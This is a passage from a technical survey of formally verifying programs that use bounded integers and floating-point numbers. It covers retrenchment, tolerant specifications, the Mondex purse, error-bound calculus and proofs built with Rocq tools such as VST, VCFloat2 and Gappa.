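If a guard is false, the abstract program fails and the refinement theorem guarantees nothing, so the user still has to prove that each guard always holds. In exchange, the rest of the proof can use ordinary arithmetic. Greenaway and colleagues asked three experienced verification engineers to prove that the midpoint of two 32-bit words lies between them, given that the sum fits, and the median time was ten minutes. Isabelle proves the same statement automatically for natural numbers.

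Reasoning directly about machine words adds a lot of proof work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, came with a 30,000-line library of supporting proofs, about a quarter of which dealt with word arithmetic. Familiar inferences fail on words. For 32-bit words, 2u = 4 does not imply u = 2, because u could also be 2³¹ + 2. AutoCorres processed the whole kernel and cut its formal description from 20,576 lines to 11,928.

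Signed and unsigned numbers need different treatment. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so a proof has to exclude it anyway, and AutoCorres reuses the existing guards against it. Unsigned overflow is legal and wraps around, and some programs depend on it. For example, a common C idiom detects overflow in x + y by checking whether the wrapped sum is smaller than x. After word abstraction, the user would have to prove that the sum never overflows, which makes the test pointless. Users can therefore switch the abstraction off for a function, or add a rule that translates the idiom into "x + y exceeds the maximum".

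A program can also check the condition while it runs. The C23 standard provides an addition operation, ckd_add, that reports whether the sum overflowed. Such checks typically take one machine instruction, according to GNU's *Practical Advice for Signed Overflow Issues*. The specification must then define what happens when the check fails. Ariane 501's computer, for example, detected its overflow and shut down.

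A limit on running time can sometimes replace a range proof. *How to avoid proving the absence of integer overflows* proposes requiring only that no overflow occur in the first n steps, where n is larger than the length of any practical run. A 64-bit signed counter that only increases by one, a billion times a second, takes about 292 years to overflow. The documentation of Creusot's *Peano integers*, a number type for verified Rust programs, recommends this approach for the lengths of data structures. The type must not allow two such numbers to be added efficiently, because a program could then start at 1 and overflow after doubling the number 63 times.

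### Numbers of unlimited size

Many languages offer arbitrary-precision integers, which occupy as many words as they need. The pigeonhole argument still applies to the memory as a whole, because a machine with m bits of storage has at most 2ᵐ states. This hardly matters for a counter, since a count of N takes only about log₂ N bits, but repeated squaring can exhaust memory in a few steps. Starting from 2, forty squarings give 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which fills about 137 gigabytes. The range precondition has therefore become a condition on memory, and Lammich accordingly proves that a program either runs out of memory or behaves as modelled.

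Arbitrary precision is also slow. In Lammich's largest binary-search benchmark, on an array of ten million elements, Standard ML code took 23.4 seconds with arbitrary-precision integers and 1.6 seconds after Lammich replaced these by hand with 64-bit integers. That replacement is unsound in general, because there was no proof that the numbers fit in 64 bits. The verified LLVM program, for which sepref had proved that they fit, took 1.0 seconds.

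Exact real arithmetic does something similar for the reals by representing each number as a procedure that can compute it to any requested accuracy. Miyamoto and Schwichtenberg (2014), in *Program extraction in exact real arithmetic*, represent the numbers from −1 to 1 as infinite sequences of the digits −1, 0 and 1, where the first digit counts halves, the second counts quarters, and so on. They extracted a program that averages two such numbers from a machine-checked proof. No rounding error accumulates, because the program can always read more digits of its inputs.

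With this representation, a program cannot always decide whether two numbers are equal. Zero has several representations, including 1 followed by −1 forever, since ½ − ¼ − ⅛ − … = 0. A program that compares two numbers digit by digit will eventually find any difference between them, but it never stops if they are equal.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether two computable real numbers are equal. For any program P, let x be the number whose nth binary digit after the point is 1 if P halts at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. Running P for n steps gives the first n digits of x. But x = 0 exactly when P never halts, so a general test for equality would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

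*Towards an API for the Real Numbers* describes a number type, used in a calculator, that can decide equality of real numbers in many common cases. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) instead makes comparison a partial operation, which need not return an answer for every pair of numbers.

Miyamoto and Schwichtenberg compare a number x with an interval from p to q, where p is less than q. Their test returns either "x is at most q" or "x is at least p". It needs only finitely many digits of x, because an approximation finer than the gap between p and q is always enough to establish one of the two. If x lies inside the interval, both answers are correct, and which one the test returns may depend on how x is represented. A specification that branches on whether x = 0 therefore has no implementation that works for every x, even with unlimited memory.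 Its author has to specify an interval around zero in which either branch is acceptable.

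## How can the rules of refinement be changed to allow approximation?

Most numerical results need an allowance like the one for comparisons near zero, and researchers disagree about where to put it. It can go in the specification, the proof obligation for each step, a sequence of increasingly accurate programs, or a measure of the distance between programs.

### A tolerance in the specification

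Suppose a program must compute f(x) for every input x in a set D. The exact specification is y : [x ∈ D, y = f(x)]. The tolerant specification, S_ε, is

y : [x ∈ D, |y − f(x)| ≤ ε]

A tolerant specification S_ε accepts any result within ε of the ideal one. Ordinary refinement then applies, because the specification permits rounded results within that tolerance. Reducing the tolerance strengthens the postcondition, so S_ε ⊑ S_δ whenever δ ≤ ε. Moving from the exact specification to a tolerant one is not a refinement, so whoever owns the specification has to agree to the tolerance first.

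The tolerance also has to suit the number format. Between 2⁴⁴ and 2⁴⁵, double-precision numbers are 2⁻⁸ apart. An ideal result halfway between two of them is almost 0.002 from both, so no double-precision program can meet a tolerance of 0.001 there. The author can restrict D to keep the results smaller, or use a relative tolerance such as |y − f(x)| ≤ ε|f(x)|.

In *Refining Real Valued Specifications to Floating Point Programs*, Bloesch and Kazmierczak point out that specifications over the reals are probably unimplementable, while specifications over floating-point numbers are not abstract and are hard to reason about. They refine the real square root in the refinement calculus as a case study, and propose a general framework based on interval arithmetic. In this framework, a program stores two machine numbers, a and b, with the ideal value x between them. To add two intervals, it adds the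 lower ends and rounds down, then adds the upper ends and rounds up, so the ideal sum always lies in the new interval. Because the interval can grow, addition preserves the coupling relation "x lies between a and b", but it does not preserve "f is within ε of x" for a fixed ε.

A small square-root program is an example of a tolerant development. Let x be a double-precision number, and let the specification be y : [1 ≤ x ≤ 4, |y − √x| ≤ ε].

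1. Add variables lo and hi, and strengthen the postcondition to lo² ≤ x ≤ hi² and hi − lo ≤ ε, with lo and hi positive. Then √x lies between lo and hi, so y := lo meets the specification.
2. Set lo to 1 and hi to 2, which makes lo² ≤ x ≤ hi² true.
3. While hi − lo is greater than ε, let m be the midpoint. If m² ≥ x, set hi to m; otherwise set lo to m.

The program rounds m² down when the machine cannot represent it exactly. Because x is itself a machine number, the rounded square is at least x exactly when the true square is, so the test is always correct. Each pass halves the gap between lo and hi, and the midpoints are exact for the first 52 passes. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ takes 20 passes. With ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ and x = 2, the loop never ends, because lo and hi become neighbouring machine numbers. No program that returns a double could meet this tolerance, because the double nearest to √2 is about 10⁻¹⁶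 away from it, and 2⁻⁶⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁸.

Users of a tolerant specification can no longer rely on an exact equation. If y is only guaranteed to be within ε of √x, they cannot conclude that y² = x, only that y² differs from x by at most ε(2√x + ε). If they pass y to a second routine that computes some function g to within δ, and g magnifies distances by a factor of at most L, the final result can be off by as much as Lε + δ. Refinement does not calculate this total, so the developer has to divide the permitted error among the routines and check that their combined error stays within the limit.

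### Floating point in the B method

The B method is a refinement method that railway companies have used since the 1990s to prove programs of typically 20,000 to 30,000 lines. Its language had only Booleans and integers, so engineers represented speeds and distances as scaled integers. Aircraft navigation needs more accuracy. One metre in the Earth's circumference of 40,000 kilometres is a relative error of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a modern inertial navigation system needs basic operations accurate to about 10⁻¹³ to achieve that.

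*The B method takes up floating-point numbers* (Burdy, Dufour and Lecomte, 2012) describes an extension of the B method that adds separate REAL and FLOAT types, so that a developer can specify a calculation over the reals and then show that the floating-point version is "close" to it.

Under IEEE 754, every operation returns a result, which may be an infinity or a NaN. The B extension instead gives each FLOAT operation a precondition, and the developer must prove that no exceptional value ever arises. Checking for infinities only at the end could miss an overflow, because a comparison could already have turned an infinity into "true" or "false". The infinity may also have the wrong sign. Over the reals, (2 × 10³⁰⁸ − 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸) − 1.5 × 10³⁰⁸ equals −10³⁰⁸, but in double precision 2 × 10³⁰⁸ overflows and the final result is plus infinity.

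In 2012 the extended tool could generate the proof obligations, but its developers still had to find a way to prove those about floating-point numbers. Burdy and colleagues wanted an approximate model of rounding because they expected proofs based on an exact one to take too much work. Even the invariants need a tolerance. For example, a rotation matrix has determinant 1 over the reals, but the determinant of its machine version is only near 1.

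### Retrenchment

Sometimes nobody can change the specification, because the customer refuses or because several machines with different word lengths must implement it. Writing every limit into the specification also multiplies its cases. *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues, 2007) estimates that an operation on n bounded quantities has about 2ⁿ − 1 cases in which something does not fit.

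Retrenchment, which Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced in 1998, leaves both models as they are and weakens the proof obligation between them. Besides the coupling relation R, the developer writes three relations for each operation:

- The within relation W limits the starting states and inputs that the claim covers.
- The output relation O describes how the outputs correspond when the step succeeds.
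- The concedes relation C, or concession, describes what may happen instead.

Let the abstract operation take input i and go from s to s′ with output o, and let the concrete one take input j and go from t to t′ with output p. Banach and colleagues require that

R(s, t) ∧ W(i, j, s, t) ∧ conc(t, j, t′, p) ⇒ ∃ s′, o. abs(s, i, s′, o) ∧ ((R(s′, t′) ∧ O(o, p)) ∨ C(s′, t′, o, p))

where O and C may also mention the earlier values. So whenever the two states correspond and W holds, every concrete step needs an abstract step that either restores the correspondence or satisfies the concession. If W says only that the inputs are equal, O says that the outputs are equal, and C is false, the obligation is an ordinary refinement condition.

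Bounded addition, which has no useful exact refinement, fits this form. Let N = 2⁶⁴ − 1.

| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| State | a natural number s | an unsigned 64-bit word t |
| add | s′ = s + i | if t + j ≤ N, then t′ = t + j and the output is OK; otherwise t′ = t and the output is FULL |

Let R be s = t, W be i = j, and O be p = OK. The concession C is "p = FULL, t′ = t and s′ > N". The proof has two cases. If t + j ≤ N, then s′ = s + i = t + j = t′, so R holds again and the output is OK. If t + j > N, the word stays the same, the output is FULL, and s′ = t + j > N, so C holds.

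The developer could instead add t + j ≤ N to W and make the concession C false. That gives a conditional refinement, but it doesn't cover overflow, whereas the original concession describes exactly what the program does in that case. Banach and colleagues describe the typical retrenchment as "like refinement except round the edges".

Any floating-point addition can break R. If R is "within ε", the sum may be off by 2ε plus a rounding error, and the developer can put that larger distance into C. The obligation then holds, but the next addition assumes that its inputs are within ε, and the previous sum may not be. Banach and colleagues use retrenchment to connect a continuous control system with a digital controller that samples it at intervals of length T. T appears only in the retrenchment and the digital model, so engineers can change it without changing the continuous model. Their analysis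 gives the order of magnitude of the error after one step, not a numerical bound.

### The objection to retrenchment

A retrenchment guarantees little about a whole run. Suppose the word holds N and a user adds 1. The abstract count becomes N + 1 and the word stays at N, so the concession holds but R is now false. Every later obligation assumes R, so the proof implies nothing about any later step. The induction that extends ordinary refinement from single steps to whole runs therefore stops at this step.

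Sometimes the two systems can start to match again, but neither model explains how. In an example from Banach and colleagues, a concrete buffer with ten places enters an error state when a user inserts an eleventh item, and a reset then empties it. The abstract buffer holds all eleven items and has no reset operation, so to match the empty concrete buffer it would have to jump to a state that none of its operations can reach in one step.

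Boiten and Derrick object that a retrenchment holds between any two specifications if the within relation, W, is strong enough. If W is always false, there is nothing to prove, and a concession that is always true has much the same effect. They also think the method encourages developers to take inexact steps throughout a project instead of confining them to one place.

Banach and colleagues accept that almost any two systems are related by some retrenchment. They compare the method to natural language, which is useful for speaking with a purpose even though people can also babble in it. The developer must write W and C down, so anyone can see how far apart the two models are, and the customer must judge whether the exceptions are acceptable in the application. They admit that adding an "or" to the obligation is drastic and wish logic offered "one tenth of a disjunction".

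This reply justifies retrenchment as disciplined documentation, but a retrenchment provides a guarantee only if someone separately shows that the concession never comes true or that it does no harm when it does.

### The Mondex purse

The best-known case of such an argument is Mondex, the smartcard purse whose verified model has unbounded transaction numbers. Its original proof connected three models. Model A describes single-step transfers and states the security properties that no transfer creates money and that the system accounts for any money lost on the way. Models B and C describe the exchange of messages between purses. Engineers proved by hand that C refines A, and Mondex became the first product to reach E6, the top level of the ITSEC security certification scheme.

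In an earlier paper also called *Retrenching the Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues added a model D, in which the transaction number cannot exceed a limit called BIGNUM. Below the limit, D behaves like C. At the limit, the number stops increasing and the purse sends a message that it is blocked. Under the concession from C to D, the two models' numbers may now differ and the purse has sent this message.

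They then estimated how long a purse would take to reach the limit. Each transaction raises the number by a random amount, about 10 on average, so that nobody can use the numbers to leak information. A heavy user making 100 transactions a day would raise it by about 1,000 daily, which they rounded up to a million a year.

- A 16-bit limit would last about two months.
- A 32-bit limit would last about 4,000 years.
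- A 64-bit limit would last more than ten trillion years.

They concluded that 32 bits were enough. That depends on how people use the card, since at one transaction per second, day and night, a 32-bit number would run out in less than 14 years. Banach and colleagues considered an attacker who tries to exhaust the numbers, but saw nothing for the attacker to gain, since this would only lock up the money on the card.

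The purse's log of failed transfers needed a different justification. The formal problem is almost the same, but the real log is so small that it will fill up in normal use. Banach and colleagues explain that the designers therefore had to make sure no new transaction starts while the log is full. Two concessions of nearly the same form can thus be acceptable for unrelated reasons, and the formula alone does not show whether either one is acceptable.

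To connect the finite purse with the original proof, Banach and colleagues built two more models, E and F, and arranged all six in what they call the Tower Pattern:

| Level of detail | Unbounded numbers | Bounded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step transfers | A | F |
| Message exchange with extra constraints | B | E |
| Message exchange | C | D |

Each column is a chain of refinements from top to bottom, and each row is a retrenchment from left to right. The diagram commutes, so every route from one model to another gives an equivalent result. A team can therefore start with a change at the bottom, such as a shorter machine word, and work out how it affects the models above, or start with a new requirement at the top and work down.

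In this case F turned out to be the same as A. Model A has no transaction numbers, so when a purse in D blocks, the corresponding purse in A does nothing. The finite purse therefore refines the abstract model in the ordinary sense, and all the security properties carry over. This does not contradict the pigeonhole argument against finite counters, which applies only if an operation reveals the count. Banach and colleagues warn that the result is delicate and depends on D changing as little as possible.

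### Ideal specifications as limits

Boiten and Derrick want a development to contain one clearly marked inexact step, as late as possible. They treat the ideal specification as the limit of a sequence of realistic ones, S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, in which the index might be the size of a buffer or the number of bits in a word. Their method allows four kinds of step:

- Replace a specification with a sequence that has it as its limit.
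- Refine every element of the sequence in the same way.
- Replace the sequence with another one that has the same limit, or a limit that refines it.
- Compromise, by picking one element and continuing with that alone.

For addition, the developer starts with unbounded addition and replaces it with a sequence Addₙ, where Addₙ requires the result to be below n. The next step refines each Addₙ to arithmetic that wraps around within the range from −n to n − 1. Finally, the developer sets n to 2⁶³ and gets ordinary signed 64-bit arithmetic. Only this last step can break correctness. The developer can reuse the earlier steps for a machine with 128-bit words.

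A limit requires a distance, and Boiten and Derrick found no single distance that suits every example. One candidate is 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of the shortest program that can tell two specifications apart, counting initialisation as one step. The distance between a buffer with n places and an unlimited one is then 2^−(2n+3), which tends to zero as n grows. But for addition the distance stays at 2⁻³ however long the words are, because a program can reveal the difference in three steps with one large input.

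The other candidate measures the share of inputs and outputs for which the refinement conditions fail. Addition now converges if the state is bounded. The buffer does not converge. Its distance stays at 1 because its failures depend on how full it is, not on which item the user inserts. For types with infinitely many values, the method counts only the values that an implementation can represent. Boiten and Derrick call this a "fudge" and are less sure that it works for the reals.

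Refining each element of a sequence can also destroy the limit. Suppose every Incₙ may increase x by 0, 1 or 2. The sequence is constant, so it converges. If we refine Incₙ to "add 2" when n is even and "add 0" when n is odd, each refinement is valid, but the new sequence alternates and has no limit. The developer must therefore make the same choice in every element. Under the program-length distance, the developer must also avoid weakening preconditions.

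The user of the final program needs someone to calculate the error of the element that the machine will run, even when the sequence converges. The buffer with 256 places behaves perfectly in any run of up to 513 calls, but a finite-precision program can have a large error in a single calculation. An example is (1 + 2⁻⁶⁰) − 1, computed with p significant bits. The answer is exact for every p from 61 upward, so the sequence converges to the ideal result. With the 53 bits of double precision, though, the program returns 0, a relative error of 100 percent.

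### Errors that are functions

In *A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations*, Westbrook and Chaudhuri (2013) calculate that error piece by piece. They argue that one number cannot describe a function's error, because the output's error depends on both the input and the input's error. They represent a function's error as another function, which takes the exact input x and a bound d on the input's error and returns a bound on the output's error.

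Their example replaces sin x with x, which saves computing time when x is close to 0. If the program receives an input that is within d of x and returns it unchanged, the result differs from sin x by at most

q(x, d) = d + x − sin x

for x ≥ 0. At x = 0.1 with an exact input, the bound is about 0.000167. At x = 1 it is about 0.159.

The rule for applying a function substitutes one error into another. If a approximates the function f with error q, and b approximates the argument x with error d, then a(b) approximates f(x) with error q(x, d). Suppose the next operation takes the reciprocal. For a nonzero number y with an error of at most d, the error of 1/y is at most

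r(y, d) = d / (|y|(|y| − d)) if d < |y|, and infinite otherwise.

For x = 0.1, y is sin 0.1, or about 0.09983, and d is 0.000167. The formula gives 0.01674, and the true difference between 1/sin 0.1 and 1/0.1 is 0.01669. The reciprocal makes the error a hundred times larger, and the bound reflects this increase. The bound is infinite when the input is so inaccurate that the machine might divide by zero. An exact refinement proof fails in that case, but this calculation continues and produces an obviously useless bound.

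Approximations can also be chained. If e₁ is within q₁ of e₂, and e₂ is within q₂ of e₃, then e₁ is within q₁ + q₂ of e₃. This triangle inequality replaces transitivity. Westbrook and Chaudhuri prove each replacement rule correct once, and a compiler can then use it in any program and combine the errors mechanically. Their rules cover both the step from reals to floating-point numbers and loop perforation, an optimisation that skips some passes of a long loop.

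The resulting error bound is an expression, and someone still has to show that it stays below the tolerance for every permitted input, which can be difficult. The error bound for a recursive function is itself recursive, and it counts as infinite if its evaluation never finishes. The floating-point bounds also resemble those of interval arithmetic, which can be far too wide when errors cancel. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives only the range −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0.

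### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | Several steps in a row | Use inside a larger program | What the user can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant specification | Transitive, because every step is an ordinary refinement | Safe wherever the surrounding code needs only the tolerant result | The result is within ε for every input in D |
| Retrenchment | Steps combine, but the possible exceptions multiply | No general guarantee once a concession has come true | A step from matching states restores the match or ends in the stated exception |
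| Limit of a sequence | Correct up to the compromise, if the sequence still converges | Depends on the chosen distance | The final program's distance from the ideal, if someone has calculated it |
| Error functions | Errors add up | The error of one part feeds into the error function of the next | An error bound that depends on the exact input |

Retrenchment works least well on long chains. Each step can end in success or in a concession, so a chain of k steps has up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations with at least one concession. Banach and colleagues can remove many of these by adding information to the relations, but this makes it harder to ensure that the result does not depend on how the steps are grouped.

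Tolerant specifications and error functions work well together for numerical programs. The customer states a tolerance ε and a set of inputs D, the rules produce an error bound q, and the developer must prove that q is at most ε everywhere in D. If inputs outside D can occur, a concession can describe what the program does with them.

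## How is a bound on rounding error proved for an actual program?

A developer can work out an error bound by hand for a few lines of arithmetic. The main difficulty with an actual program is keeping questions about the programming language separate from questions about the numbers.

### A bound by hand

The dot product of two lists of n numbers, x and y, is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. Matrix multiplication consists of many dot products. Suppose a program computes each xᵢyᵢ and adds it to a running total, from left to right.

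In the standard model, each operation multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. The product x₁y₁ picks up one factor from the multiplication and one from each of the n − 1 additions, which makes n. No other product picks up more. The computed result is therefore

x₁y₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙyₙ(1 + θₙ)

where each 1 + θᵢ is a product of at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. If nu is less than 1, two inequalities limit the size of θᵢ:

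- The factors multiply to at least (1 − u)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nu. So θᵢ is never below −nu.
- They multiply to at most (1 + u)ⁿ. Because (1 + u)(1 − u) is less than 1, (1 + u)ⁿ is less than 1/(1 − u)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(1 − nu). So θᵢ is at most 1/(1 − nu) − 1 = nu/(1 − nu).

Numerical analysts write γₙ for nu/(1 − nu). Subtracting the exact dot product from the computed one gives

|error| ≤ γₙ (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

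For n = 1,000, the bound depends heavily on the format:

| Format | nu | γₙ |
|---|---|---|
| binary64 (double) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| binary32 (single) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| binary16 (half) | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 | no bound |

The missing bound for bfloat16 reflects a real loss of accuracy. If all 1,000 numbers are 1, the running total reaches 256 and stays there, because 257 lies halfway between the machine numbers 256 and 258 and the tie rule rounds it to 256. The program therefore returns 256 instead of 1,000.

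The bound also depends on the order of the additions. If a program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pair sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only ⌈log₂ n⌉ additions, or 10 for n = 1,000. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) formalises a bound for this kind of sum, with ⌈log₂ n⌉ in place of n. For 1,000 numbers in bfloat16, the bound is about 4 percent of the sum of their absolute values.

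A small γₙ does not guarantee a small relative error. If positive and negative products nearly cancel, so that their sum is only a millionth of |x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|, the relative error can be a million times γₙ. The derivation also assumes that nothing overflows or underflows.

### Three theorems

A C program has loops, arrays and pointers, and a proof that mixes these with inequalities about rounding quickly becomes unmanageable. Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, separate the two with functional models, which are mathematical functions that describe what a program computes. One model, f, works on machine numbers, and the other, r, works on real numbers. If s(x) is the true solution for input x, the proof consists of three theorems:

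- Implementation: the C program returns exactly f(x).
- Rounding: for every x in a stated range D, f(x) is finite and |f(x) − r(x)| ≤ ρ.
- Method: for every x in D, |r(x) − s(x)| ≤ μ.

By the triangle inequality, the program's result is within ρ + μ of the true solution for every x in D.

The implementation theorem is an ordinary refinement with no tolerance. The C program and f perform the same machine operations, so the proof needs no real numbers and can treat floating-point addition as an unknown function. The two approximate steps concern only mathematical functions, which are much easier to reason about than C code.

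Appel and Kellison prove the implementation theorem with the Verified Software Toolchain (VST), a library for reasoning about C programs in Rocq. They prove the rounding theorem with help from VCFloat2, another Rocq library, and the method theorem with general libraries for real analysis. Since all the proofs are in the same logic, Rocq can also check that they fit together. Kellison and Appel did this in 2022 for a C program that solves a differential equation.

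### A verified square root

Appel and Bertot (2020), in *C-language floating-point proofs layered with VST and Flocq*, verified a short C function that computes square roots in single precision. They took it unchanged from a collection of verification challenges. It works as follows:

1. If x ≤ 0, return 0.
2. Set y to x if x is at least 1, and to 1 otherwise.
3. Replace y with (y + x/y)/2, and repeat this step as long as y gets smaller.
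4. Return y.

This is Newton's method. If y is too large, x/y is too small, and their average is a better estimate.

Over the real numbers, the loop would never finish for x = 2, because each pass gives a smaller value that is still above √2. It finishes on a machine because y can pass through only finitely many machine numbers. A real-valued copy of the program would therefore be no use as a model, so Appel and Bertot compare the machine version directly with √x, using one accuracy theorem that covers both rounding error and the method's own error.

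Their implementation theorem has no precondition. For every single-precision x, if the C function returns, it returns fsqrt(x), where fsqrt is a Rocq function that follows the C code almost line by line. VST does not prove that a C program finishes, but Rocq accepts only functions that always finish, so Appel and Bertot had to prove that the loop in fsqrt ends. They did this by mapping machine numbers to natural numbers in a way that preserves their order, and showing that y keeps decreasing.

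The accuracy theorem does have a range precondition. If 2⁻¹²² ≤ x < 2¹²⁵, then

|fsqrt(x) − √x| ≤ 3 × 2⁻²³ × √x

which is a relative error of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The precondition is needed because the proof must show that no step of the loop produces an infinity or a NaN. For x ≥ 1, the argument without rounding goes like this:

- Throughout the loop, y lies between √x/2 and x, so x/y lies between 1 and 2√x.
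- If x is at most 4, then y + x/y is at most 8, which easily fits.
- If x is greater than 4, then 2√x is less than x, so y + x/y is less than 2x. This fits if x is below half the largest machine number.

Rounding can push each of these values slightly past its limit, so the full proof needs a margin. The theorem's limits are stricter than the format requires, since normal single-precision numbers run from 2⁻¹²⁶ to almost 2¹²⁸. Appel and Bertot think they could probably raise the upper limit. The function may well be accurate for inputs outside these limits, but the theorem does not cover them.

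The proof of the error bound starts with x between 1 and 4, so the square root lies between 1 and 2, where machine numbers are 2⁻²³ apart.

- If y is more than 16 × 2⁻²³ above √x, the next pass makes it smaller even after rounding, so the loop cannot stop yet.
- Once y is within 16 × 2⁻²³ of √x, an exact pass would leave an error of (y − √x)²/(2y), or about 2⁻³⁹ at most. The proof allows 2⁻²⁴.
- Rounding in the division, the addition and the halving adds at most 5 × 2⁻²⁴. Gappa, a tool that bounds errors with interval arithmetic, proves this automatically.
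- The total is 6 × 2⁻²⁴, which equals 3 × 2⁻²³.

The proof extends the bound to other inputs by scaling. Multiplying x by 4 and y by 2 leaves the significand of every intermediate result unchanged and only shifts the exponents, so the same bound on the relative error holds until an exponent gets too close to the limits of the format.

Combining the two theorems takes twelve lines. The specification "return fsqrt(x) for every x" refines the tolerant specification because it has a weaker precondition and a stronger postcondition. Separating the proofs also let Appel write the one about C without knowing how to use Gappa, and Bertot write the numerical one without knowing how to use VST.

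### Method error, rounding error and slack

The square-root proof allows a method error of 2⁻²⁴, roughly 30,000 times the error of about 2⁻³⁹ that it needs to cover. Proofs often contain slack like this because a loose bound is easier to prove than a tight one.

In *Auto-active Verification of Floating-point Programs via Nonlinear Real Provers*, Rasheed and Konečný (2022) measured how much each part contributes. They worked in SPARK, a programming language for safety-critical software, and approximated sin x by x − x³/6 for x between −0.5 and 0.5.

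| Part of the bound | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| Method error | 2.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.59 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rounding error | 1.61 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.89 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Slack in the rounding analysis | 1.57 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.04 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Slack that the prover needs | 2.11 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.80 × 10⁻⁹ |

The separate figures for method error and rounding error are estimates from millions of random inputs, so they are not proved. The theorem bounds only the total difference between the single-precision result and sin x, at 0.00025889. Switching to double precision hardly improves the accuracy, because the method error is about 16,000 times the rounding error. Adding the next term of the series, x⁵/120, would reduce the method error to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

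The proof for a program that calls this routine can use only the routine's proved bound, so the slack in that bound carries over. Rasheed and Konečný verified a function that applies the routine twice to approximate sin(sin x). Because sine never magnifies distances, the two error bounds add up to 0.00051778, twice the routine's own bound.

They also verified a single-precision sine function adapted from a library by the company AdaCore for safety-critical software. For x between −802 and 802, its result is within 0.00019 of sin x. The function first subtracts a multiple of π/2 to bring x close to zero, then evaluates a short polynomial. The proved error bound is 0.00018 for the subtraction and below 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the polynomials, so a much better guarantee would require a tighter bound on the subtraction.

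Sometimes reducing the method error increases the rounding error. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, verified a C program that simulates a vibrating string with fixed ends. The program divides the string into short pieces and time into short steps. It computes the displacement of each point as

next = 2 × current − previous + a × (left − 2 × current + right)

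where left and right are the current displacements of the neighbouring points, and a depends on the speed of the wave and the size of the grid.

A naive analysis of this formula gives an error bound that doubles with every step. After k steps it is proportional to 2ᵏ × 2⁻⁵³, which would mean that the program soon produces nothing but noise. In reality the errors largely cancel. If one value is wrong by 1, the resulting errors l steps later are never negative and add up to only l + 1 across the whole string. Since each step adds a new error of at most 78 × 2⁻⁵² at each point, the error after k steps is at most

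78 × 2⁻⁵² × (1 + 2 + … + (k + 1)) = 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2)

For 1,000 steps this is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The naive bound would be around 10²⁸⁵.

The bound of 78 × 2⁻⁵² is valid only if every displacement stays between −2 and 2. Boldo and colleagues prove that the displacements stay in this range by using the error bounds for the preceding steps. The range condition and the error bound therefore depend on each other, so the proof has to establish both at each step before moving to the next.

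A finer grid reduces the method error but requires more steps, which increases the rounding error. In a test with a wave of height 1, the lowest bound on the total error obtainable from the proof was about 0.02. The actual error was usually about a million times smaller. Almost all of the bound is slack, which comes from constants that the team had not tried to improve. A customer who needs an accuracy of 0.001 could not rely on the theorem, even though the program probably achieves that accuracy.

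*Trusting Computations* (2012) reports that the proof took several months of work and over 16,000 lines of Rocq for a program of a few tens of lines. Even so, one step remained an axiom. The claim that the spreading errors are never negative depends on a known inequality about Jacobi polynomials, and Boldo and colleagues judged that checking it by machine would take an immense effort.

### Automating the bound

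Software can do much of this work for a single formula. Appel and Kellison demonstrate VCFloat2 on one step in the simulation of a weight on a spring, in single precision:

x + h(v + (h/2)(3 − x)), with h = 1/32, 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 and −2 ≤ v ≤ 2

The subtraction 3 − x is exact, because the two numbers are within a factor of two of each other. Multiplying by h or dividing by 2 only changes the exponent, unless the result underflows. That leaves the two additions, with relative errors δ₁ and δ₂. Apart from terms that total less than 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the error is

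δ₂x + δ₁v/32 + δ₂v/32

Each δ is at most 2⁻²⁴, so this is at most 4.125 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 2.46 × 10⁻⁷. VCFloat2 proves that the total error is below 1/4,000,000.

The shortcuts create side conditions. For example, the user can mark the final sum as a normal number, which removes one error term, but VCFloat2 must then prove that the sum is at least 2⁻¹²⁶. The formula has five such conditions. If VCFloat2 cannot prove one of them, there is no theorem until the user removes the mark that caused it. Once VCFloat2 proves all five, the theorem also guarantees that the result is finite.

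Other tools use different methods. Gappa computes an interval for each value and each error, and produces a proof that Rocq can check. FPTaylor expresses the error as a function of the inputs and the individual roundings, approximates this function with a Taylor expansion, and searches for its maximum. Appel and Kellison compared the bounds on standard test formulas in double precision, four of which appear here:

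| Formula | Gappa | FPTaylor | VCFloat2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rigidBody1 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| doppler1 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| turbine3 | 40 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| jetEngine | 8,300,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2,100 |

All these bounds are valid, but a bound of 8,300,000 is useless when the error is at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Interval arithmetic can badly overestimate the range of a formula that repeats a variable, such as x − x, and jetEngine is a fraction with 48 operations. FPTaylor avoids this problem, but its search can be slow. On three related formulas, it took an average of 37 minutes each, compared with 17 seconds for VCFloat2 on a faster computer.

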